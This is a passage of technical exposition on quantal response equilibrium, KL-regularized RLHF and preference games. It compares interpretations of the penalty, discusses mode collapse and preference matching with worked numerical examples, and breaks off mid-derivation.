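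### What the stories imply for welfare

The four accounts imply the same choice frequencies but different levels of well-being. Suppose A is worth 1 on average, B is worth 0, and τ = 1. The logit formula then predicts that people choose A 73% of the time and B 27%. The table compares letting people choose with giving everyone A. The taste row assumes that shocks average zero and sums utilities across people. The two cost rows assume a default that gives A and B equal probability, and the attention row assumes people initially think each option is equally likely to be better.

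| Source of randomness | Average welfare when people choose | Average welfare if everyone gets A |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0.73 | 1 |
| Varied tastes | 1.31 | 1 |
| Effort of control | 0.62 | 1 |
| Cost of attention | 0.62 | 1 |

If the 27% who choose B are making a mistake, each of them loses 1, and giving everyone A would help. We should then discount their choices as evidence of what is good for them. If they choose B because they like it better, giving everyone A makes them worse off, and average utility falls from 1.31 to 1. An outsider who sees only the 73–27 split cannot tell which is true.

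Like the mistake account, the cost accounts treat B as the worse choice in this example, but they give a different reason for why people choose it. People know that B is worse, or could find out, and sometimes choose it anyway because avoiding it isn't worth the effort. They earn 0.73 and lose 0.11 to effort or attention, which leaves 0.62. The effort is a real loss that the mistake account leaves out. Correcting people's choices afterward would recover the lost payoff but not the effort they had already made.

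The remedy also depends on why people sometimes choose B. If their problem is attention, telling them that A is better would raise the average to 1. That wouldn't help someone who already knows A is better but struggles to act on it, though a simpler procedure or a better default would. With an uneven default, where people choose B 90% of the time without trying, the same formula gives A only 23% of the time.

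### Why choice frequencies cannot decide between them

Each account predicts the same probabilities for a given menu, so data on how often people choose each option from that menu cannot distinguish them. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, prove a broader equivalence among a model with information costs, a model of the brain with random utility, and a rule stated purely in terms of choices. A scientist may have good reasons to prefer one of these models, but those reasons must come from something other than the choice data.

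The difficulty grows if we don't know the distribution of the shocks. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that a QRE can then match any behavior that gives every action some probability, in any finite game. This holds even if we require the shocks to be independent across actions, or require them all to have the same distribution but let them depend on each other.

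Goeree and colleagues illustrate the result with a choice between payoffs of 1 and 2. The better option has no shock. The worse option has a shock of +2 with probability p and otherwise a negative shock just large enough to make the average zero, so it has the higher total payoff with probability p. For p = 0.9 the negative shock is −18, which is absurd as a description of most decisions, but the general definition of a QRE allows it.

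Haile and colleagues also conclude that if any payoffs are compatible with any behavior, we can learn nothing about unknown payoffs from behavior in a single game. This matters more for preference data than their previous point. They think a good fit is informative only to the extent that the added assumptions about shocks could have failed, but they do not conclude that QRE is wrong.

Goeree and colleagues answered with a narrower definition. In a regular QRE, every action must have positive probability, probabilities must vary smoothly with payoffs, and raising an action's payoff must make it more likely. An action with a higher payoff must also be more likely than one with a lower payoff, a condition they call monotonicity. In one matching-pennies game, these conditions allow only 16.7% of the possible combinations of behavior.

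In Ochs's game, monotonicity requires player 1 to choose heads at least half the time and player 2 to choose heads between 20% and 50% of the time, which allows 15% of the possible combinations of choice frequencies. The first three blocks of data satisfy this requirement. The last four periods do not, because player 1 chose heads only 45.5% of the time although heads paid more. This is why the fitted equilibrium is at the corner of the allowed region where the Nash equilibrium lies. With 512 choices, the shortfall from 50% is about two standard errors, so it could be chance.

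Regular QRE makes the model falsifiable again, but it doesn't establish whether the randomness is error. If anything, monotonicity is easier to defend for mistakes than for tastes. Goeree and colleagues consider three options with average payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, where the shocks to the first vary far more than the shocks to the others. People then choose the first option much more often than the second, despite its lower average payoff. This seems strange as a pattern of mistakes, and Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence for it. It is ordinary for tastes, since a dish that some people love and many dislike can sell better than one that everybody finds acceptable.

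The usual applications avoid these problems by assuming independent, identically distributed shocks, which is why the 2018 primer dismisses the objection of Haile and colleagues. It adds that researchers normally fit the same model to several versions of a game, which restricts the model further. But Haile and colleagues point out that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version. Turocy's estimates of λ vary from 1.57 to 3.31, and then to infinity, within one experiment with fixed payoffs. So λ doesn't seem to be a stable measure of how careful people are.

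*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) applies a test that does not assume the logit form to a series of matching-pennies experiments. The test rejects QRE on the pooled data, but for more than half of the individual subjects, it does not reject QRE. Those failures to reject are weak support for QRE, since each person supplies few choices. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat the average of many people as one noisy person, as a single preference model does with its annotators.

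Even if we assume the logit form, we can't fully separate payoffs from randomness by observing play. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, try to recover both from play in two-player zero-sum games. The logit formula depends only on the ratio of payoffs to randomness, u/τ, so doubling both leaves behavior unchanged. A careful player with little at stake can therefore look the same as a careless player with a lot at stake.

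Virk and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the overall size of the payoffs in advance. If the play is varied enough, they can then estimate both the payoffs and τ, with errors that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. If the assumed size is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate of τ is wrong by the same factor. The relative importance of the different payoffs still comes out right, because behavior reveals that but not their absolute size. An unknown default μ would make the payoffs even harder to identify, because the formula then depends on u_j/τ + log μ_j, and a suitable μ could explain any choice probabilities without any payoff differences.

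Asking people the same question twice can help distinguish error from preference. Goeree and colleagues observe that perception errors may lead the same person to answer differently when they see the same stimuli again. Stable tastes would not, so repetition separates differences between people from noise within them, although a person's tastes can also change from day to day. Changing the menu helps too. Suppose A and B are equally good, and we add an exact copy of B. If each item has an independent shock, people choose one of the two Bs two-thirds of the time. In Matějka and McKay's model, they treat the copies as a single option and still choose B half the time.

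### Randomness that a designer imposes

In Ochs's experiment, the players were people, and λ was estimated from their behavior. The preference game is played by policies, and people affect only the payoffs, by judging which response wins. A developer picks τ and μ before training, and training makes the policy follow the formula. The policy's randomness is therefore not evidence about anyone's mistakes or tastes, and a perfect fit to the formula would show only that training had converged.

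Calling the anchored equilibrium a QRE adds little. Under the unrestricted definition that Haile and colleagues examined, every policy that gives all responses some probability is a QRE of every preference game over those responses. The anchored equilibrium often fails the stricter definition, regular QRE, which requires responses with higher payoffs to be more probable. In the two-response example at τ = 0.1, A has the higher win rate, but the policy gives B more often. The policy satisfies the logit formula if we add τ log μ(y) to the payoff of each response y, but that term comes from the developer's choice of reference model, not from people's comparisons.

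The identification problem also disappears for this part of the randomness, because the developer knows μ and τ and can compute the win rates from the policy, up to a constant. An economist studying people has no such record of what produced the noise.

The dispute between error and preference does apply to the annotators. When 30% of comparisons favor B, perhaps 30% of people prefer B, or perhaps everyone prefers A and each judgment has a 30% chance of being a mistake. The preference model assigns A the same 0.7 probability of being preferred in both cases. If the 30% are mistakes, a developer who wanted to discount them would replace 0.7 with 1 before training. At τ = 0.1, this would raise the anchored policy's probability of giving A from 45% to 94%.

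The penalty moves the policy toward whichever answer the reference model favors, which is B in this example, and does not correct for annotators' mistakes. It would have the same effect whether the annotators were careless or meant every answer. Treating the spread of the anchored policy as an allowance for human error therefore misidentifies the source of the randomness and sometimes gets the direction of the correction wrong.

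Engineers can justify adding randomness to strategies without a theory of human error. In *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019) reward both players for randomness because the model used for planning may be wrong, for instance when it relies on old surveillance of the terrain. The weight on randomness reflects how much a player distrusts that model. Savas and colleagues note that equal weights for the two players produce a QRE. The equation is the same as in Ochs's game, but the randomness in their example is a precaution against a faulty model rather than the result of players' mistakes.

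A behavioral reading would need separate evidence. A researcher would have to estimate τ and the default from human choices, then test the model's predictions on new choices. Even then, the result would describe how people play a game against each other, which annotators don't do.

It also wouldn't be enough to show that the randomness matched real differences in taste. In the example with 73% choosing A, varied tastes raised average welfare to 1.31 because each person got the option they liked. A policy that gives B to a random 27% of people, regardless of their tastes, averages only 0.73, which is less than the 1 it would average by always giving A. To do better than always giving A, the policy would need some evidence in the prompt of what the person prefers.

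## Does a regularized agent have a different goal, a prior belief or a form of insurance?

If the randomness comes from the developer rather than from people, the developer needs a reason for it. Researchers in reinforcement learning have offered three. Closeness to μ may be part of the agent's goal, express a prior belief about which responses are good, or protect against errors in the reward. These reasons are easiest to compare in RLHF, which has only one agent. The comparison also applies to the preference game, where each player solves the same problem with win rates in place of rewards.

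Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B, and seven choose A. As in the earlier 70–30 example, the fitted reward of A is log(7/3), or about 0.85, above that of B. The reference model μ gives A 10% of the time. The regularized policy is proportional to μ(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), so at τ = 0.25 the odds of A rise by a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The policy gives A 77% of the time and B 23%, whatever the developer's reason for regularizing.

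### A changed goal

The most literal reading is that the agent wants exactly what the objective rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show how to fold the penalty into the reward, which becomes

$$r'(y)=r(y)+\tau\log\mu(y)-\tau\log\pi(y).$$

The term τ log μ(y) favors responses that are common under the reference model. In the example, it cuts A's advantage from 0.85 to 0.30. The last term, unlike an ordinary reward, depends on how often the policy gives a response. If two responses were otherwise equally good, a reward maximizer would be indifferent between giving either one and mixing them. The regularized agent gains τ log 2 by mixing them evenly, so its goal concerns the whole distribution of its responses.

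An economist who inferred this agent's preferences from its behavior would therefore include the reference model in those preferences. As with any unknown default, the economist could not separate it from the annotators' reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that any non-uniform prior over actions can be included in the reward without loss of generality.

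A developer might well want such a goal. Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model should not always give the single best text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Maximizing reward alone would make it do so, which would destroy the variety of its output and its usefulness as a measure of uncertainty. On this view, staying close to μ is a goal in its own right, worth giving up some reward for.

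The goal can also conflict badly with the reward when one choice affects later ones. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state the agent picks again, earning 1 if the new number is within 0.1 of zero and losing 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it does.

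The best plan is to pick a negative number and then a number near zero. But with an entropy bonus of weight 1, confining the second choice to a tenth of the range reduces the bonus by log 10, or about 2.3, and raises the reward by only 2. The optimal policy under the bonus enters the bad state about 58% of the time. In the experiment, soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-maximizing algorithm, settled in the middle of the bad half of the range. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which does not maximize entropy, found the good half.

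More training would not help, because the bad choice is optimal under the regularized objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states of this kind can make the entropy-maximizing policy at a chosen state take any form, without changing the reward-maximizing policy. They also found the effect in realistic control tasks. Soft actor-critic learned to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path under simplified physics but failed under realistic physics, where PPO succeeded. They do not conclude that entropy bonuses are generally harmful, since the bonuses help in tasks that benefit from robust exploration.

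Text generation can have the same structure. Suppose a model can start an exact calculation or give a vague answer, and μ finishes such calculations correctly one time in ten. Finishing correctly every time then adds a penalty of 2.3τ, while a vague answer adds none. This difference makes the policy less likely to start the calculation at all.

### The reference model as a prior

The formula for the regularized policy looks like Bayes' rule, with μ(y) as the prior and exp(r(y)/τ) as the likelihood. Levine derives it by defining an event, "this response is optimal", with probability exp(r(y)) given response y. A probability cannot exceed one, so rewards cannot be positive, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that we can shift any bounded reward to meet this condition without changing the optimal policy.

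In the example, we can shift the rewards to 0 for A and −0.85 for B. We then draw 100 responses from μ, keep every A, and keep each B with probability (3/7)⁴, or 3.4%. About ten As and three Bs remain, so A makes up 77% of them. The regularized policy is therefore the distribution of the reference model's responses that pass this random filter.

Korbak and colleagues call this distribution the posterior and write it π\*. They show that maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π\*), a standard way of approximating a posterior. In their view, this explains why the penalty is there and separates choosing a target from reaching it.

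Reading the regularizer as a prior belief is more than algebra only if exp(r/τ) is the probability of something that someone observed. Levine concedes that the definition of optimality can look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice". Korbak and colleagues treat the assumption that the policy is optimal as the evidence, but this is not an observation. The economics survey describes the approach as "computation, not statistical inference".

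Comparisons can supply a real likelihood in a special case. Suppose the developer knows that people split 70–30 but not which response they favor, and gives A a 10% chance of being the favorite. Each vote for A multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each vote for B divides them by 7/3. If A wins seven votes to three, its lead is four votes, so the developer should be 77% confident that A is the favorite. The regularized policy matches this belief because 1/τ is also four. At τ = 1 the policy would match the belief after a single vote for A, which is 21%, and at τ = 0.1 it would match the belief after a ten-vote lead. In this example, τ has the right value only if 1/τ equals A's lead in the annotators' actual votes.

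Treating the reference model as a prior belief also raises a problem, because its 10% is how often it writes A, which need not be the probability that most people prefer A. A text can be rare under μ because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

Even a correct posterior would not imply this policy. A developer who is 77% sure that most people prefer A, and wants to please most people, should always give A. Choosing each option with the probability that it is best, a method called Thompson sampling, makes sense for a learner that can find out from the results whether it was wrong.

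Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, interpret exp(r) differently. They assume that an annotator has an implicit distribution over responses and prefers one response to another in proportion to their probabilities. The exponential of the fitted reward is then proportional to that distribution, which is 70% A and 30% B in the example. That distribution could serve as the policy without a reference model. Multiplying it by μ lowers A's share to 21% at τ = 1, without any new information about the annotators. Dumoulin and colleagues also warn that the assumption may fail when annotators have diverse viewpoints.

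The formula also does not account for uncertainty about the rewards. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes a problem in which one action gives a reward of 1, another has a fixed but unknown reward that is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and all the others give slightly less than 1. The uncertain action has a 50% chance of being the best. With ten actions and τ = 1, the formula gives it a probability below 4%, because its average reward is zero, and gives about 85% to the eight actions that cannot be best. Lowering τ makes the uncertain action even less likely to be chosen, although trying it once would show whether it is the best.

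*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) gives a multi-step example in which an agent must keep moving right along a chain of states, at a small penalty per step, to learn whether the last state holds a prize or a loss. The usual method makes a fresh 50–50 choice at each step, so the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the chain. A policy based on the true posterior needs two attempts on average. *EUBRL* (2025) addresses the same weakness by adding a variable for the agent's uncertainty, so that the agent explores more when it knows less.

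These failures matter most for agents that are still collecting data, and RLHF often works from a fixed set of comparisons. But they show that the formula does not describe a belief about which action is best, since a reward estimated from ten votes has the same effect on the policy as an equal reward estimated from ten million.

The user's replies in a conversation are partly random, which adds a further difficulty. Levine shows that an agent that assumes its actions will be optimal also assumes good luck. At τ = 1, it values an equal chance of 0 and −10 at about −0.7, so it prefers this gamble to a certain −2, although the gamble averages −5. Levine corrects this with an approximation that does not let the agent revise the odds of chance events.

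### Insurance against errors in the reward

A varied policy can keep working when conditions change. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) describes a robot experiment in which a policy trained with an entropy bonus learned to push a puck to its goal by many routes. When the researchers added an obstacle, some of those routes still worked. A policy trained without the bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle.

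Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, make this idea exact for errors in the reward. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the estimated reward of y exceeds the true one. Suppose an imaginary adversary picks these errors to hurt the agent, subject to

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\tau}\le 1.$$

The most the adversary can take from policy π is exactly τ KL(π‖μ), the RLHF penalty. To see why, write q(y) for μ(y)·exp(Δ(y)/τ), so that Δ(y) = τ log(q(y)/μ(y)). The average error under π is then

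$$\sum_y\pi(y)\Delta(y)=\tau\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q)].$$

The constraint makes q sum to at most one, so the last divergence cannot be negative. The loss is largest when q = π, which makes the worst error τ log(π(y)/μ(y)). The RLHF policy therefore has the highest guaranteed reward across all errors that meet the constraint.

In the example, the worst case lowers A's reward by 0.51 and raises B's by 0.34. Both responses are then worth 0.34, so the agent has no reason to favor either. Always giving A has a higher estimated reward than the agent's policy (0.85 instead of 0.65) but a lower guaranteed reward (0.27 instead of 0.34). As insurance, the agent gives up 0.20 of estimated reward to raise its guaranteed reward by 0.07.

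The insurance reading depends on the type of regularizer. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that with an entropy bonus and no reference policy, the worst-case errors never lower a reward, which makes the insurance reading odd in that case. The equivalent KL penalty toward a uniform policy allows decreases as well. They also show that the same policy can correspond to different worst-case errors under different penalties. To protect against changes in how the environment responds, rather than errors in the reward, Eysenbach and Levine have to train on a more pessimistic reward than the one they care about.

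### Which errors does the penalty cover?

Under the constraint, the adversary cannot lower one reward without raising another. The guarantee therefore does not quite cover the classic failure, in which a reward model badly overrates one strange response and is right about the rest. But the guarantee weakens only slightly as long as the error is below about τ log(1/μ(y)). For a response with a one-in-a-million probability under μ, that limit is 3.5 at τ = 0.25. An error of 3 would weaken the guarantee by about 0.04, and an error of 5 by about 1.5.

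The insurance gives common responses almost no protection. For B, which μ gives 90% of the time, the limit is 0.03. If annotators overrate confident answers and the reference model already gives mostly confident answers, the penalty favors the same answers that the annotators overrate.

The limit on covered errors is higher for rarer responses, but it grows too slowly to match the uncertainty in their rewards. Suppose annotators compare responses drawn from μ, and the reward model learns about each response separately. A response with probability one in a million under μ appears in the data one ten-thousandth as often as one with probability one in a hundred, so the standard error of its estimated reward is about 100 times as large. The limit on covered errors is only three times as large. A real reward model generalizes across similar texts, which narrows this gap by an unknown amount.

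Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to an inaccurate reward. They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio π(y)/μ(y) instead of its logarithm. This penalty guarantees a policy competitive with the best one that the data cover well. They also prove that this guarantee is impossible in a game with general preferences. A policy's quality in such a game depends on how it does against rivals, so good data about the policy itself are not enough.

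The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. The constraint limits an average of exp(Δ/τ), which can be finite only if large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. This rules out heavy-tailed errors, which become rare more slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a matching result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they expect future sources of reward may not be.

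The preference game avoids this problem because an error in a win rate can never exceed one. At τ = 0.1, any response that μ produces less than once in about 22,000 samples is covered against even the largest possible error. But the same penalty applies to responses that people truly love, so full cover nearly excludes those too.

Horwitz and colleagues treat risk explicitly. They keep the KL penalty but give more weight to bad outcomes, and they let the developer specify whether the risk concerns opponents, prompts or groups of annotators. In their experiments, safety improved consistently with no significant fall in the average win rate. With only the KL penalty, a developer cannot choose the type of risk, because μ and τ alone determine which errors the penalty covers.

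### What should happen when the data grow?

The three readings imply the same policy after ten comparisons, but they differ on what should happen if annotators make many more comparisons and still favor A by 70% to 30%.

If closeness to μ is a goal, τ need not change as data accumulate. If μ is a prior, the lead for A grows in proportion to the number of comparisons n, and τ has to fall as 1/n. If regularization is insurance, it should weaken as uncertainty falls. The standard error of the fitted reward gap falls as 1/√n, from 0.69 after ten comparisons to 0.07 after a thousand, so τ should fall at that rate too. In the table, all three start at τ = 0.25, and the resulting probability of B is in brackets.

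| Comparisons | Goal | Insurance | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 (23%) | 0.25 (23%) | 0.25 (23%) |
| 40 | 0.25 (23%) | 0.125 (1%) | 0.0625 (0.001%) |
| 1,000 | 0.25 (23%) | 0.025 (nearly 0%) | 0.0025 (nearly 0%) |

RLHF with a fixed τ matches the goal column. More comparisons make the estimated reward more accurate, but the gap between A and B converges to 0.85. If a million annotators split 70–30, the RLHF policy would still give B 23% of the time. A true posterior, by contrast, accumulates evidence from every comparison.

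Some algorithms adjust the regularizer as they learn. K-learning, introduced in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018), recalculates τ before each episode. It also adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, which shrinks as the agent tries them. Tarbouriech and colleagues set a separate τ for each state and action. Their formula implies τ = σ/√(−2 log p), where σ measures the remaining uncertainty about the reward and p is the probability that the optimal policy visits that state and takes that action. As σ goes to zero, so does τ. These methods encourage the agent to try uncertain actions, whereas insurance should make it avoid them, but both effects should fade as the agent learns.

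A developer could defend a constant τ as insurance against errors that more data of the same kind would not remove. Korbak and colleagues note that many RLHF studies hired annotators only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that annotators agreed with researchers in only 63% to 77% of cases. More votes from the same annotators would repeat any bias they share. But then τ should fall when the developer recruits a more representative group or finds a way to correct the bias. The insurance should also cover errors like that bias, which can affect common responses as easily as rare ones.

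The penalty works as a goal if τ stays the same whatever anyone learns about the annotators. The developer then treats closeness to the reference model as valuable in itself and gives it a fixed weight. At τ = 0.25, a response ten times as common under μ as another gets an advantage equal to a 64–36 majority, no matter how many people vote.

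## When do the policy's probabilities match what people choose?

If 70% of people choose A over B, a policy that represented them literally would give A 70% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference matching in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It is the strictest test of whether a regularized policy expresses people's intended preferences, because it allows the reference model no influence on the policy's probabilities.

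With more than two responses, matching requires a rule for how people choose among all of them. Xiao and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by assuming that the share of people who would choose y is proportional to exp(r(y)). The matching policy's probabilities are therefore proportional to exp(r(y)).

### What RLHF aims at instead

The best RLHF policy is proportional to μ(y)·exp(r(y)/τ). As with the anchored equilibrium, this follows because r(y) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) must be the same for every response at the optimum. The policy matches people's choices for every possible reward only if τ = 1 and μ is uniform.

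At τ = 1, the policy in the 70–30 example gives A exactly 70% of the time if μ is uniform, but only 21% of the time if μ(A) = 0.1, as in the previous section. The reward is exactly right in both cases, so better data would not bring the 21% closer to 70%.

A different τ can cancel the effect of μ on a single question. If 70% of people prefer A and μ(A) = 0.1, the policy chooses A 70% of the time when τ = 0.28. But on another question where 60% of people prefer A, the same μ and τ make the policy choose A only 32% of the time. If μ(A) = 0.9 on the first question, no value of τ brings A down to 70%.

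### Bias and collapse

Xiao and colleagues call the effect of μ an algorithmic bias, to distinguish it from errors in the reward. Small values of τ add a second distortion by exaggerating majorities. Even with a uniform reference, they find that at τ = 0.1 a majority above 70% becomes a probability above 99%, though by the formula a 62% majority is enough.

They call the extreme case, in which the minority's response almost disappears, preference collapse. A reference model that strongly favors one response can also cause it. When they sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preference probabilities were much closer to even. They suspect length is part of the cause. If each token has a probability of 60%, a response ten tokens longer is about 165 times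 less likely.

Such ratios between particular texts overstate the loss of opinions, because an opinion can have many wordings.

Changing the divergence does not remove the bias. Xiao and colleagues consider the family of f-divergences, which average a convex function f of π(y)/μ(y) over the reference model's responses. If two responses have the same reward, then for any smooth, strictly convex f, the best policy multiplies their probabilities under μ by the same factor, which preserves their ratio. Matching would require equal probabilities. With forward KL and τ = 1, the policy in the 70–30 example gives A 27% of the time if μ(A) = 0.1 and 68% if μ is uniform, so the uniform reference no longer gives an exact match.

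### A regularizer that matches

Xiao and colleagues then work backward from the policy they want. They add an unknown function R(π(y)) to the reward and ask which R makes the matching policy optimal. At the optimum, moving a little probability between responses cannot help, which requires

$$r(y)+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=\text{constant}.$$

A matching policy has r(y) = log π(y) + constant. Substituting this leaves R + πR′ = −log π + constant. The left-hand side is the derivative of πR, so integrating and dividing by π gives

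$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

Neither constant affects the optimum. For instance, the average of C₂/π(y) under the policy is just C₂ times the number of responses. This leaves an entropy bonus, whose weight has to be exactly one because the Plackett-Luce model, read as a random utility model, already fixes how much people's choices vary at a given reward.

This regularizer worked badly on text. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and lower values usually mean more natural text. Llama-2-7B did better, at 7.15 compared with 5.48 under standard RLHF, but one of its sample outputs repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times.

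The matching policy would almost always produce nonsense because there are so many possible texts. OPT's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Suppose a billion of them are sensible and each has a reward 20 higher than every other string. If each other string has a weight of 1, the sensible strings have a total weight of about 5 × 10¹⁷, compared with about 10⁴⁷ for the rest. Nobody wants this result, but the policy does match the reward model's predictions about choices that no annotator faced.

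Treating each text as a separate answer also distorts the probabilities of sensible answers. If A has ten equally good wordings and B has one, matching gives the ten versions of A a combined probability of 96% instead of 70%. A developer would have to decide which texts count as the same answer before the policy could match people's opinions.

To keep the text readable, Xiao and colleagues bring the reference model back. Responses with a probability of at least α under μ get the entropy bonus, and rarer ones get the usual KL penalty. They prove that the policy then matches preferences among the responses that get the bonus. In the 70–30 example with μ(A) = 0.1, the policy gives A 70% of the time if α = 0.1. If α = 0.3, A no longer gets the bonus and its probability falls to 19%, slightly less than under standard RLHF. The reference model still determines which responses get the bonus, although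 it no longer weights them.

Xiao and colleagues trained both models on a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, using 112,000 training examples. For each of 12,500 test prompts, they generated two responses and measured the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B at τ = 1, the average fell by about 29%, from 2.23 nats with standard RLHF to 1.57 with α = 0.3. On OPT-1.3B, they report a 41% improvement, from 1.16 to 0.68.

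The OPT figure comes from τ = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues divide the learned reward by τ in these experiments, so the target is a reward ten times as large, which implies much stronger majorities. They argue that this rescaling may correct an imperfect reward model, but it makes the two headline figures hard to compare. At τ = 1, the best improvement on OPT was 24%.

The remaining mismatch is also large. A model that always chose a response with a 21% chance of being preferred, according to the reward model, would score 1.57. The trained Llama model's responses grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the aim was to preserve diversity. The thresholds are also doubtful, because at most ten responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and a text of a hundred tokens almost never does. The experiments therefore presumably applied α to single tokens,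 while the proof concerns whole responses.

### Is collapse a failure of training or its target?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common KL settings specify a target with a single mode, or peak. If so, even a training run that reached its optimum would produce collapse. The RLHF formula shows how this can happen, since with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, a reward difference of 0.46 is enough for odds of 99 to 1. When rewards tie, the odds stay the same as under μ, for any τ. *SAGE* (2026) describes this effect in models that learn from automatically checked answers, where rare but correct solutions stay rare even though they earn the full reward.

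*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to everything that μ does. The apparent conflict with the conclusion above comes from different meanings of "collapse". In the 70–30 example with μ(A) = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, RLHF still gives B some of the time, but only 0.2%, although 30% of people prefer it.

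Training can also remove more variety than its target requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal policy, so training must lead to a different one. Suppose one available policy gives valid answers 99% of the time and is 5 nats from the base model, while a more varied one is valid 95% of the time and 1 nat away. The objective favors the narrow policy when τ is below 0.01, because its 0.04 advantage in validity then outweighs its additional penalty of 4τ for distance from the base model. The paper offers this mechanism as a qualitative prediction.

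A low KL divergence during training doesn't show that the policy has kept its variety. In *ARMOR* (2026), a stronger penalty sharply reduced KL(π‖μ), which the penalty targets, but KL(μ‖π) fell much more slowly. KL(μ‖π), the forward KL, is large when a policy drops responses that the reference model often gives. Penalizing it directly may not solve the problem either, since *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that large rewards can outweigh that penalty too.

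Most of this work concerns mathematics and similar tasks, where collapse removes alternative solutions rather than minority opinions. But the formula is the same in both settings, and the reward affects the policy in the same way. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. Xiao and colleagues' simplest example supports this explanation, since without a regularizer, a 51% majority for one response is enough to make the policy never give the other.

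### Can a game match preferences?

The preference game's equilibrium can mix responses without any regularizer, but its probabilities don't always match what people choose. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that if no comparison is an exact tie, the equilibrium mixes if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. Any mixture then contains at least three responses. When only two responses are available, the game always gives the majority's choice, even if the majority is 51%.

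Liu and colleagues also find that Condorcet winners are rare in a standard model of rankings. Each labeler builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. With three labelers, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. With a large odd number of labelers, it falls almost in proportion to one over the number of responses. They conclude that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularization.

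This result depends on a small panel judging many responses. In the ranking model, a labeler puts y above y′ with probability w(y)/(w(y) + w(y′)), where w is a response's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry form, so the response with the highest weight is a Condorcet winner in the whole population. For a fixed list of responses with one highest weight, a large enough panel would almost certainly have the same Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium would choose only that response. Some of the variety that the game preserves therefore reflects which labelers happened to be on the panel.

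Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a policy can match every pairwise comparison only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. If they do, the response with the highest reward beats all others, so the unpenalized game gives only that response. Unless responses tie for the highest reward, the game therefore mixes responses only when exact matching is impossible.

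A different payoff might help. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the win rate t with a transformed payoff Ψ(t). They first ask when the equilibrium stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If X, Y and Z form a majority cycle and all beat W, the Smith set is X, Y and Z. Assuming no ties and a Ψ that is continuous at one half, the equilibrium stays inside the set in every game if and only if

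$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)\quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{for } t<\tfrac12.$$

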